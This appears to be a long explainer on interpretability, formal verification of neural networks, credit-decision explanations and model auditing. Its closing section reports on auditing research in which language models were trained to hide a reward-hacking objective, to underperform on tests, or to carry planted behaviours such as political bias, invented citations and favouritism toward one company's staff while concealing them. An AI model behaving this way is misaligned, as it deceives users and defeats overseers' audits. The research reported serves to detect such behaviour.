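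The global version uses the average chance that two applicants get the same decision, where the first is picked at random and the second is picked at random from those who gave the same answers to the chosen questions. For the lender, this average is 50% with no questions, 78% with steady income, 81% after adding past default, 88% after adding home ownership and 100% with all four. Bassan and colleagues proved that the average never falls when a question is added, so one can start with all the questions and keep removing whichever lowers the average least, as long as it stays above the target. With a target of 80%, this leaves steady income and one other question.

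If the averages come from a fixed dataset, the procedure takes polynomial time for any model that itself runs in polynomial time, including a neural network. The corresponding problem for one decision is NP-hard for networks and tree ensembles. For single trees, the same contrast holds when the input variables are independent. The procedure guarantees only that no variable can be dropped from the set it finds, so a different set may be smaller. The average can also hide a rule that affects very few people in the dataset.

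A set of variables is less informative than an account of how the decision depends on them. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, shows that an explanation that covers only nearby inputs can be much shorter than one that covers all inputs. Rao also proves that any explanation much simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs. Rao measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that computes the function, so a large network can have a short, exact explanation if a short program computes the same function.

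### Worst cases and working tools

The results in the table are about the hardest models of each form, and the models people train may be much easier to explain, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers often translate tree ensembles into logical formulas and use solvers, programs that search for a combination of values that makes a formula true. For neural networks, they use verifiers, which try to prove that a decision can't change while some inputs vary.

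Tools for explaining a neural network's decisions are improving quickly. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) first looks for a reason in a simplified version of the network, then restores detail as needed. For a network that classifies traffic signs, *FAME* (2026) reports producing explanations in 7.4 seconds, compared with 185 seconds for an earlier tool. The explanations contained 322 input variables on average, slightly fewer than the earlier tool's 338.

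The networks are still small. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) tested how run time grows with image size on a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, chosen so that fewer runs would hit the time limit. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports speed-ups of up to ten times on small networks. On medium-sized networks, verifiers can't always determine whether an input matters, so the paper uses a weaker definition of an explanation that allows for such cases.

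Darwiche describes another approach, which is to compile the model into a logical form. Compiling is hard but only has to be done once, and the complete reason for any decision can then be computed in time proportional to the size of the form. For the applicant (1,0,1,1), the complete reason is "steady income, and a home or a long-held account", which combines both of the smallest sufficient reasons. But the compiled form can be very large, and a complete reason may be too complicated to read.

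Darwiche also shows how to get more informative reasons from numeric variables. In his tree for age and body mass index (BMI), a 42-year-old with a BMI of 28 gets a yes. A reason built only from the intervals these values fall into is "at least 40, with a BMI from 27 up to 30". A more general reason is "at least 18 with a BMI of at least 27, or at least 40 with a BMI of at least 25". From the general reason, the person can see how far each value could move without changing the answer.

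An explanation that takes little computation can still be hard for people to use. A list of 322 pixels, for example, is hard to understand until someone displays it as an image. The smallest sufficient reason is easier to compute for linear models than for trees, but people in the experiment in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) found trees easier to follow than logistic regression.

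### Shapley values for scores and decisions

Shapley values are often much easier to compute for a model's score than for its yes/no decision. In a linear model, a variable's Shapley value for the score is its contribution minus its average contribution. For the applicant (1,0,1,1), steady income gets 1, the home and the account get 0.5 each, and the past default gets −0.5. Steady income therefore counts twice as much as the home for the score, though it counts five times as much for the decision.

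*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) found the same difference for additive models. When each variable has a small set of possible values, computing Shapley values takes polynomial time for the score but is #P-complete for the decision. Rounding the model's weights can make the calculation for the decision practical. The choice of output also matters for logistic regression. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proved that computing Shapley values for the model's predicted probability is #P-hard, but a lender that explains the log-odds instead only has to explain a weighted sum.

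A boosted model's score is the sum of its trees' outputs, so each feature's Shapley value is the sum of its Shapley values in the individual trees. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that these values can therefore be computed in polynomial time, while Shapley values for an ensemble that decides by vote are computationally hard.

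The result also depends on how one fills in the answers the lender hasn't learned. Suppose a lender's file includes postcode, which the model doesn't use but which correlates with income. The conditional version of Shapley values fills in income from people with the same postcode, so postcode can receive a nonzero value. The interventional version fills in the missing answers without regard to postcode, so postcode gets zero, but this version may test combinations of answers that no real applicant has. Two tools can therefore report different Shapley values for the same decision and both be correct. Marzouk and colleagues list the interventional version as computable in polynomial time for single trees when the averages come from a dataset, and the conditional version as NP-hard.

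### What LIME and SHAP give up

Exact explanations can take a lot of computation, so people often use approximations. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes altered copies of an applicant's data, runs the model on them, gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original, and fits a linear model to the results. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, but the explanation depends on how closeness is defined.

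Suppose we explain the decision for applicant (1,0,1,1) by fitting a linear model to the lender's decisions on that applicant and the four others who differ in one answer. The steady income gets a weight of 1 and everything else gets 0, because income is the only answer that reverses the decision when changed alone. If we instead fit the model to all 16 applicants, weighted equally, the steady income gets 0.75 and the other variables get 0.25 each. The five-applicant model gives the home no weight, although the home belongs to one of the smallest sufficient reasons.

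SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) is a family of methods for computing or estimating Shapley values. Its general-purpose method, KernelSHAP, also fits a linear model to altered copies. According to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), its calculation is very close to LIME's, but KernelSHAP weights the copies so that the result approaches the Shapley values as the number of copies grows. LIME's usual weights don't do this, according to *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP.

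Both methods can give different results when rerun with new random copies. *s-LIME* (2022) describes several attempts to make LIME more stable. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) adds confidence intervals and a test for whether the sample is large enough, so users can at least see the sampling error. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME in a comparison on artificial data.

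More copies can't fix a mismatch between the explanation and the question. Suppose a lender asks for more paperwork on large loans unless the applicant has already supplied a payslip, a tax return and a bank statement. An applicant for a large loan supplies all three, so the lender asks for nothing more. The three documents guarantee this decision whatever the size of the loan, and no set of facts about this application guarantees it if any of the three is left out, so the size is irrelevant to the decision. Yet if all 16 combinations of loan size and documents are equally likely, the exact Shapley value is 17/64 for the size and −15/64 for each document, so the irrelevant variable has the value largest in magnitude.

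*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree with the same problem, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant variables can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of variables. An applicant who reads the ranking as a list of reasons would be misled, though the value for the loan's size is defensible, because a large loan makes a request more likely when the lender knows little else.

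*On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) scores each variable by the share of minimal sufficient reasons that include it. For the applicant (1,0,1,1), the steady income scores 1, the home and the account score 0.5, and the past default scores 0. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, LIME's rankings overlapped with the formal ones by 0.39 to 0.68, and SHAP's by 0.44 to 0.67. Part of this gap comes from how the scores are defined, since even exact Shapley values differ from the formal scores.

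*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) compares SHAP's output with exact Shapley values on small datasets. SHAP put some pairs of variables in the wrong order, which is an estimation error. On several of the datasets, the exact values themselves ranked irrelevant variables above relevant ones, which better sampling would not correct.

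## Verifying properties of each form

A sufficient reason is already a small proof, because it guarantees one decision. Verification extends this kind of guarantee to any set of inputs that someone can describe exactly. A property consists of such a set and a condition that the model's output must meet for every input in it. Researchers most often study local robustness, which means that no change of at most ε in any input variable reverses a decision. For a model f and an input x, this becomes

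f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

A verifier is a program that checks whether any allowed input breaks the condition. It either finds such an input (a counterexample), proves that none exists, or runs out of time. An attack that searches for adversarial examples can find a counterexample but can't prove that none exists, so a failed attack doesn't show that the condition holds.

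### Linear models and single trees

For a linear model, the proof takes one line. If each input variable changes by at most ε, the score changes by at most

ε·(|w1| + |w2| + … + |wn|)

The decision is safe if the score is further from zero than changes to the answers can move it. Suppose the lender's four answers can take any value, not just 0 and 1. The weights 2, 1, 1 and 1 add up to 5, so the score moves by at most five times the largest change to any answer. With a threshold of 2.5, an applicant with only a steady income and a home scores 0.5, so the approval stands if each answer changes by less than 0.1. An applicant with four yeses scores 2.5, so the approval stands if each answer changes by less than 0.5.

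Some properties cover all applicants at once. For example, if none of the weights is negative, no applicant can lose an approval by changing a no to a yes. A lender with thirty questions can verify this by checking the signs of thirty weights, instead of comparing about 16 billion pairs of applicants who differ in one answer.

Each leaf of a decision tree covers a box of inputs, with a range for each variable, and the allowed changes around an input also form a box. If that second box overlaps no leaf with the opposite decision, the changes can't alter the decision. Darwiche's tree for age and body mass index (BMI) outputs yes for a 42-year-old with a BMI of 28. If both numbers can change by up to 2, the age stays at or above 40 and the BMI at or above 26, where every leaf outputs yes. If they can change by up to 2.5, the box includes someone aged 39.5 with a BMI of 26, for whom the tree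 outputs no. The work of checking grows only in proportion to the number of leaves and variables.

The lender's question about lost approvals takes slightly more work to answer in a tree, because it involves comparing every approving leaf with every refusing leaf. The lender's tree has four of each, so there are 16 comparisons.

### Ensembles of trees

With many trees, every leaf of one tree can overlap leaves of all the others. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that even deciding whether a sum of trees ever gives a positive score is NP-complete. Their proof encodes 3-SAT as an ensemble. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true".

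Each clause becomes a tree with three tests. The tree adds 1 to the score if the clause is satisfied and subtracts the total number of clauses if it isn't. With 13 clauses, satisfying all of them gives a score of 13, while a single failure leaves at most 12 − 13 = −1. The ensemble therefore has a positive score for some input only if the puzzle has a solution.

To find the smallest change that reverses a decision, Kantchelian and colleagues translate the ensemble into a mixed-integer linear program. This is a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be 0 or 1, and general-purpose solvers exist for such problems. The translation has four parts:

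1. Each test gets a variable that is 1 if the test is true. If p stands for "income is below 30" and q for "income is below 50", the program includes p ≤ q, because anyone below 30 is also below 50.
2. Each leaf gets a variable. Exactly one leaf per tree has the value 1, and it has to agree with the tests on its path.
3. The values of the chosen leaves must add up to the opposite decision.
4. Among all solutions, the solver looks for the one closest to the original input.

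If the closest solution requires a change of 3, the solver has proved that no smaller change works. Despite the hardness result, run times were acceptable for the models the researchers trained. On handwritten digits, boosted trees and random forests were about as accurate as other kinds of model but easier to fool than any of them, even a neural network. The researchers then added more than 11 million altered digits while training a boosted model. This made it the hardest to fool of all the models they compared, without lowering its accuracy.

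### Neural networks that keep aircraft apart

Linear programming, a standard method, can check the property within one linear region of a ReLU network, where the same neurons are on throughout. But there can be far too many regions to check them all. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (*Reluplex*, 2017) point out that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so they designed a verifier that avoids checking the regions one by one where it can.

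Reluplex treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables. At first it allows them to violate the rule that the output equals max(0, input), and then it repairs the violations one by one. It splits the problem into one case with the neuron on and another with it off only when the same neuron has needed five repairs. It also narrows the range of each variable as it works. After it had split about 10% of the neurons, this narrowing often determined whether the rest were on or off.

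The researchers tested it on ACAS Xu, a system in development that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. The original version used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and there was concern that this was too large for certified aircraft hardware. A set of 45 neural networks could replace the table using less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden neurons and takes five numbers as input: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

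Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of tests can cover every combination of distances, angles and speeds. Reluplex gave these results for four of the properties:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
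| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for the one network tested |

The 41 proofs in the second row took about 110 hours in total and more than 1.5 million splits. The 35 failures in the third row turned out to be acceptable, so the property needed correcting rather than the networks. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice and may therefore keep recommending a turn when the other aircraft is already far away.

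### Bounds and splits

Current verifiers rely heavily on bounds, which limit how high or low each neuron's value can go. The network for fraud checks shows how they work. Its output is

max(0, u + v) − 2·max(0, u + v − 1)

Suppose u and v can take any value from 0 to 1, and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1. The simplest method follows intervals through the network:

1. The sum u + v lies between 0 and 2, so the first neuron does too.
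2. The sum u + v − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so the second neuron lies between 0 and 1.
3. The output therefore lies between 0 − 2·1 = −2 and 2 − 2·0 = 2.

These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. An output of 2 would require u + v to be 2 for the first neuron and at most 1 for the second. The method misses this contradiction because it treats the neurons as independent.

Splitting on the second neuron solves the problem. If the neuron is off, u + v is at most 1 and the output is u + v. If it is on, u + v is at least 1 and the output is 2 − u − v. The output lies between 0 and 1 in both cases, so the true range is 0 to 1 and the property holds. But each split can double the number of cases, so 20 splits can produce about a million cases.

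Better bounds can make a split unnecessary. The verifier can place one straight line above max(0, z) and another below it, instead of using an interval, and carry these lines through the network. With z = u + v − 1, the second neuron is at most (u + v)/2, so the output is at least (u + v) − (u + v) = 0. For the upper bound, any line a·z with a slope between 0 and 1 lies below the neuron's true value. A slope of 0 or 1 gives an upper bound of only 2 on the output, but a slope of ½ makes u + v cancel and gives a bound of 1. Verifiers search for good slopes by gradient ascent, adjusting them in small steps to tighten the bound. In larger networks the bounds remain somewhat loose, so the verifier still has to split, but it can discard a group of cases as soon as the bounds prove the property for that group.

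### The 2026 verification competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) summarises a yearly competition in which researchers compare verifiers. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

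| Networks | Weights | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Classifier for 200 kinds of object (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |

The winner usually needed less than three seconds for an ACAS Xu problem. Difficulty depends on more than the number of weights, since the largest network, VGG-16, was easier to verify than the transformers, which are nearly 2,000 times smaller. One reason is that some VGG-16 properties allow changes to only a few pixels, and one allows changes to only a single pixel. Another is that transformers multiply activations together and use functions that are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU.

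The percentages also depend on the choice of problems. The transformer and CIFAR-100 problems exclude images for which a basic method could easily find a proof. But a deliberately simple entry, which tries an attack and then calculates bounds without splitting, solved 46% of the main track. Each image problem also covers only small changes to one picture, so proofs for 177 pictures would guarantee nothing about the next picture the classifier receives.

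Verifiers can have faults too. The winner gave one incorrect result, and another leading tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94. The worst entry gave 955, and its developer attributes its poor performance partly to a last-minute bug in how it reported counterexamples. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the winner. But the designers had already removed most images with adversarial examples, so a verifier that wrongly reported proofs would probably not be caught, and the competition can't confirm whether ACT's proofs are correct.

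Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their calculations, so a case very close to the decision boundary can give different results on different machines. Ladner and colleagues hope that future competitions will require verifiers to output their proofs so that a separate program can check them. Such checks may become more important as developers use AI to write verifiers. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, placed second and solved 3,108 problems without a recorded error.

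### What certified training costs

Certified training makes a network easier to verify. For each training image, the training algorithm uses bounds to calculate how badly the network could do under any allowed change to the image, then adjusts the weights to improve this worst case. The competition included networks trained this way. The table shows results for the narrower design on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

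| Images and allowed change per colour value | Correct on unaltered images | Proved correct for every allowed change | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The best ordinary networks classify nearly 100% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but they use larger designs, so certification doesn't account for the whole difference. The first two rows compare networks of the same design, and training for changes of 8/255 instead of 2/255 lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 26 percentage points. One possible reason is easiest to see in a linear model. Its score can move by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so a larger ε calls for smaller weights, which limit how strongly the model can respond to fine detail.

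The certified figures are also far below the 74% accuracy that adversarially trained networks reach against a standard set of attacks at 8/255. But if the proofs are correct, no attack within the allowed range can push accuracy below 35.5%.

Making the first network in the table wider raised its ordinary accuracy to 85.4%, but the share of images with a proof fell to 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the images, so the wider network may be just as robust but harder to verify.

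### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

None of these verifiers use information about what a network's parts do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such information could make proofs shorter. They also wanted proofs about accuracy over all possible inputs instead of proofs about small changes to one input.

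"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" describes 151 small transformers trained to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations. This would soon become impossible with longer sequences or a larger vocabulary.

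In these models, the attention head first gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is one smaller, then copies whatever it attends to. For the sequence 49, 49, 49, 50, it gives 53% of its attention to the 50 and the rest to the three 49s. If the three 49s are replaced with 45s, the 50 gets more than 99%. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

Because each number contributes separately and order has little effect, a proof can skip most of the sequences. It only has to check those with at most three different numbers and assume the worst about order. This proof needs about 2^25 operations, four million times fewer than checking every sequence, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. A proof that uses more of the explanation needs only 2^21 operations but guarantees just 70.2%.

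The guarantee gets weaker because the explanation is incomplete. It leaves out small effects of each part of the model that look like noise, and a proof has to cover the case where they all combine in the most harmful way. If 100 errors each add or subtract 0.1 at random, their total is typically about 1, but the worst case is 10. In some of the shortest proofs, the guaranteed accuracy was close to zero even though the model was almost always right. The explanation of modular addition is also incomplete, so a proof based on it would have the same problem.

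Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing a proof and found that, for proofs of the same length, a more accurate explanation generally gave a tighter bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes compact proofs as a way to judge explanations from any source, since an accurate explanation leads to a tight bound and a simple one leads to a short proof. A plausible but wrong explanation of a network can't produce a tight bound.

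### Why large language models are out of reach

The largest network in the competition's main track has 138 million weights. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, has nearly 60 times as many, and its transformer design is the hardest kind to verify. The set of inputs is also enormous. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^250 possible prompts of just 50 tokens.

Even with faster verifiers, someone would still have to specify what to prove. For ACAS Xu, engineers can define "directly ahead" as a range of angles and distances. Nobody has a comparable formula for "never helps anyone make a weapon" or "doesn't deceive the user", because whether an answer is harmful depends on what it means and what the reader does with it.

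When no formula can define a property, researchers have tried using a second network to define it. In one set of competition problems, a network generates pictures of a car at a requested distance. No formula over pixels defines what counts as a picture of a car 20 metres away, so the designers attached a second network that estimates the distance from the picture, and the two networks are verified together. The winner solved 20 of these 21 problems. But each proof shows only that the second network's estimate matches the request. If both networks make the same mistake, the property can hold for a picture that shows the car at the wrong distance.

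In another set of problems, a language model converts a sentence and several rewordings of it into lists of 30 numbers, and the designers draw the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier must prove that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box, or find a counterexample. The winner solved all 1,080 problems and found counterexamples in 662 of them. But a point in the box may not correspond to any real sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside it, so a proof about the box is only a rough substitute for a proof about all sentences with the same meaning.

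### Are guarantees for powerful AI attainable?

Gross and colleagues see formal proofs as one possible way to make powerful AI systems safe, and they expect that keeping those proofs short will require interpretability. Proofs about ACAS Xu that once took hours now take seconds, which is a reason for optimism. Developers also might not have to verify a whole language model. The designers of the sentence problems suggest using a small verified network to filter messages before they reach a larger model.

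Supporters can also point to control systems, where engineers have proved properties that hold in every state within set limits. The competition included 12 such problems, with networks of 1,000 to 4,000 weights that combine a controller with the equations of the system it controls. The winner solved all of them, and for six it proved that the system always stays safe. In principle, engineers could do the same for a more powerful AI by describing the world it acts in and proving that none of its actions leads to harm.

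The main objection is that such a proof depends on the accuracy of the description. In another set of problems, the verifier proves that a controller keeps a drone stable, but the "drone" is a small network trained to imitate the physics of a real one. The proof applies to the real drone only if the imitation is accurate enough. An equivalent proof for a language model would need a description of the people who read its answers and how they might act on them. A verified filter doesn't need this description, but it guarantees much less. Even if it correctly classifies every message in its boxes, the larger model can still give a harmful answer to a message it lets through.

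The transformers that picked the largest of four numbers had a single attention head, and researchers understood them well, but unexplained noise still greatly weakened what the shortest proofs could guarantee. In a language model, such errors can build up across many layers. Gross and colleagues identify this as a key obstacle to their method, and it would remain even if people agreed on exactly what to prove.

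## Auditing a model through what it stores

An auditor often has no precise property to prove, so they must look for anything in the model that should not be there. This is easiest when the model is a scorecard, a linear model that gives each answer a small whole number of points. Anyone who has the scorecard can recompute a decision and see the reasons for it.

### Reasons for a refusal

American lenders must tell refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal. The duty comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency in charge of the regulation. A lender with a scorecard can compute the reasons as points lost:

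points lost on a variable = average points in a comparison group − the applicant's points

The variables with the largest losses are the reasons. Under the commentary, the comparison group can be either all applicants or those who scored at or just above the pass mark.

An applicant with a clean record and a home but no steady income or long-held account gets 2 points under the lender's formula, 2·x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 ≥ 3. If all 16 combinations of answers are equally common, the losses are as follows.

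| | Applicant's points | Average at exactly 3 points | Points lost | Average of all applicants | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| No past default | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Home ownership | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Long-held account | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both methods put steady income first and the account second, so the letter would give those two reasons.

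The CFPB requires the reasons in a lender's letter to be factors that the system scored. The lender must include every main reason, even one whose connection with repayment is unclear, such as the age of the applicant's car. But the letter needn't explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A lender also can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, which is insufficient under the regulation quoted in *Reg B Adverse Action*.

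A letter can meet all these requirements without telling the applicant what to do. This applicant is one point short, and either a steady income or a long-held account would supply that point, although income is the top reason.

The reasons also depend on which formula the lender stores. The formula 3·x1 + 2·x2 + x3 + x4 ≥ 4 makes the same 16 decisions as the original. Under the original formula, an applicant who has only a steady income loses half a point on each of the other three variables, compared with all applicants on average. Under the second, the same applicant loses a whole point for the past default and half a point on each of the other two. A letter based on the original formula would give three equal reasons, while a letter based on the second would put the past default first. Both would accurately describe the points the lender used.

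### Explaining decisions of more complex models

Both of the CFPB's methods require each variable to have its own points. In an additive model, the height of each variable's curve serves as its points. In a forest or a neural network, the effect of one variable depends on the others, so there are no separate points to compare.

Shapley values can extend the method. In a linear model, the points an applicant loses against the average of all applicants are the Shapley values of the score with their signs reversed. A lender with boosted trees can therefore compute Shapley values and report the most negative ones as its reasons. But two tools can compute different Shapley values for the same applicant and so give different reasons. Under the commentary, a lender may use any method whose results are substantially similar to those of its two examples. This standard is hard to apply to a network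 because neither example gives a result for one.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), which began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles a person in that position to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula doesn't meet this requirement, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be enough.

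For the lender's applicant, that explanation could be "a long-held account would have led to approval", which is a minimum change. Minimum changes are easy to find for a scorecard but hard to find for ensembles and networks, so a company with a complex model may have to use a change that works without knowing whether a smaller one exists.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a related right. A person affected by a significant decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. These systems include most of those used to assess creditworthiness.

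### Substitutes for a deleted variable

Regulation B doesn't allow a scoring system to use race, religion, sex or other protected characteristics as variables, with an exception for age. An auditor can check a scorecard for these variables in seconds, but finding out whether another variable acts as a proxy for one of them is much harder.

Suppose half of a lender's past applicants belong to a protected group, and its staff took one point off each member's score. In the lender's city, 90% of the group and 10% of everyone else live in the north. A linear model trained to predict these scores from group membership and living in the north gives the first a weight of −1 and the second a weight of 0.

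The lender then deletes group membership and retrains the model. If the other answers are unrelated to group and address, the best weight for living in the north is now −0.8, because 90% of northern applicants belong to the group, compared with 10% of the rest. Members of the group lose 0.72 points on average and everyone else loses 0.08. The gap is 0.64 points, so nearly two thirds of the original penalty remains.

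The usual black-box test would miss this. An auditor submits two applications that are identical except for group membership, and both get the same score. Reading the scorecard reveals the −0.8, but the number could be the same if people in the north really did default more often. To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs to know which past applicants belonged to the group and whether they repaid, and the scorecard stores neither.

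The reason for using such a variable now matters more under American law. Under the old version of Regulation B, a neutral criterion could be unlawful because of its effects on a protected group. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April, removed this "effects test". A neutral criterion now breaches the regulation only if it is a proxy "designed or applied with the intention" of advantaging or disadvantaging people because of a protected characteristic. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it.

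Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says that the rule takes effect on 21 July 2026 and that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency. Lenders can't stop measuring effects altogether because, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026), they can still be liable for those effects under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. The rule also does not change the duty to give reasons for a refusal.

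An auditor can't tell from a weight what anyone intended. The weight would be −0.8 whether somebody chose the address as a substitute for group membership or the learner merely fitted the old scores. Evidence of intention has to come from design documents, messages and earlier versions of the model.

### What each level of access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls access to such records "outside-the-box" and distinguishes it from access to the model itself.

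| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Run test sets and search for harmful outputs |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible outputs | Use that information to guide the search |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and the ability to train the model further | Run stronger attacks, study features, look for dormant abilities |
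| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results | Trace faults to data and decisions, design better tests |

Gradients make searching for failures much faster. For a small colour image of 3,072 numbers, an auditor without the weights can estimate the effect of each number by changing one at a time, which takes 3,072 extra queries. An auditor with the weights can calculate all the effects in one backward pass. Casper and colleagues point out that many black-box attacks are slower versions of white-box ones. In others, attackers develop an input on an open model and then try it on a closed one.

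White-box access also lets an auditor change activations directly, which can expose failures that are hard to trigger with any input the auditor would think of. The auditor still needs to check a failure found this way, because real inputs might never produce those activations.

An auditor who can train the model further can also bring back knowledge that unlearning has only hidden, which black-box questions alone might miss.

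Probing a model's activations can help auditors investigate suspected discrimination. Casper and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that may adjust its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against the suspicion than any number of sample conversations. If a classifier could tell, that would prove less, since a network can store a property without using it.

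Black-box tests have advantages of their own. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because the results show how the system behaves and the same tests work on any kind of model. Black-box tests also carry less risk of leaks. A commercial chatbot may combine a network with filters and hidden instructions, so someone who studied only the weights could misjudge what users will see.

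Developers worry that auditors could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors analyze the models remotely without copying the weights, or work at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors handle secrets under legal duties of confidentiality.

Their paper lists what auditors can do with each level of access, but it doesn't measure how many more faults they find with greater access. Researchers have tested this by planting faults in models and asking auditors to look for them.

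### Planted objectives and behaviours

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game with a language model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective and not to reveal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, or getting a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted. Three of the four teams identified the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). In another 2025 game, auditors could not identify models that deliberately performed badly on tests with black-box access alone.

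Such games need skilled people, who can't play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 behaviours planted in it. The behaviours include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inventing citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety.

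They planted each behaviour with either sample conversations that showed it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to reveal the behaviour when asked. The easier targets learned from example answers that concealed the behaviour. The harder ones also learned from answers that revealed it, which the training method penalised.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one more tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any matched the planted behaviour. It made 16 attempts on each target with each tool.

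| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Target continues plain text, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's next message, with a second model's help | 53.2% |
| Auditor supplies the first words of the target's answer, with a second model's help | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
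| Changing activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. They work because the models learned to hide a particular behaviour when answering as an assistant, and the tools take them out of that role. One target model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When it had to write the user's message, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tested how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 14 of 16 runs. None of the white-box tools helped find this behaviour.

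White-box tools helped mainly with the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker secrecy training. On these models, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger secrecy training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. For the hardest group, which had learned from conversations, no tool of any kind raised the rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

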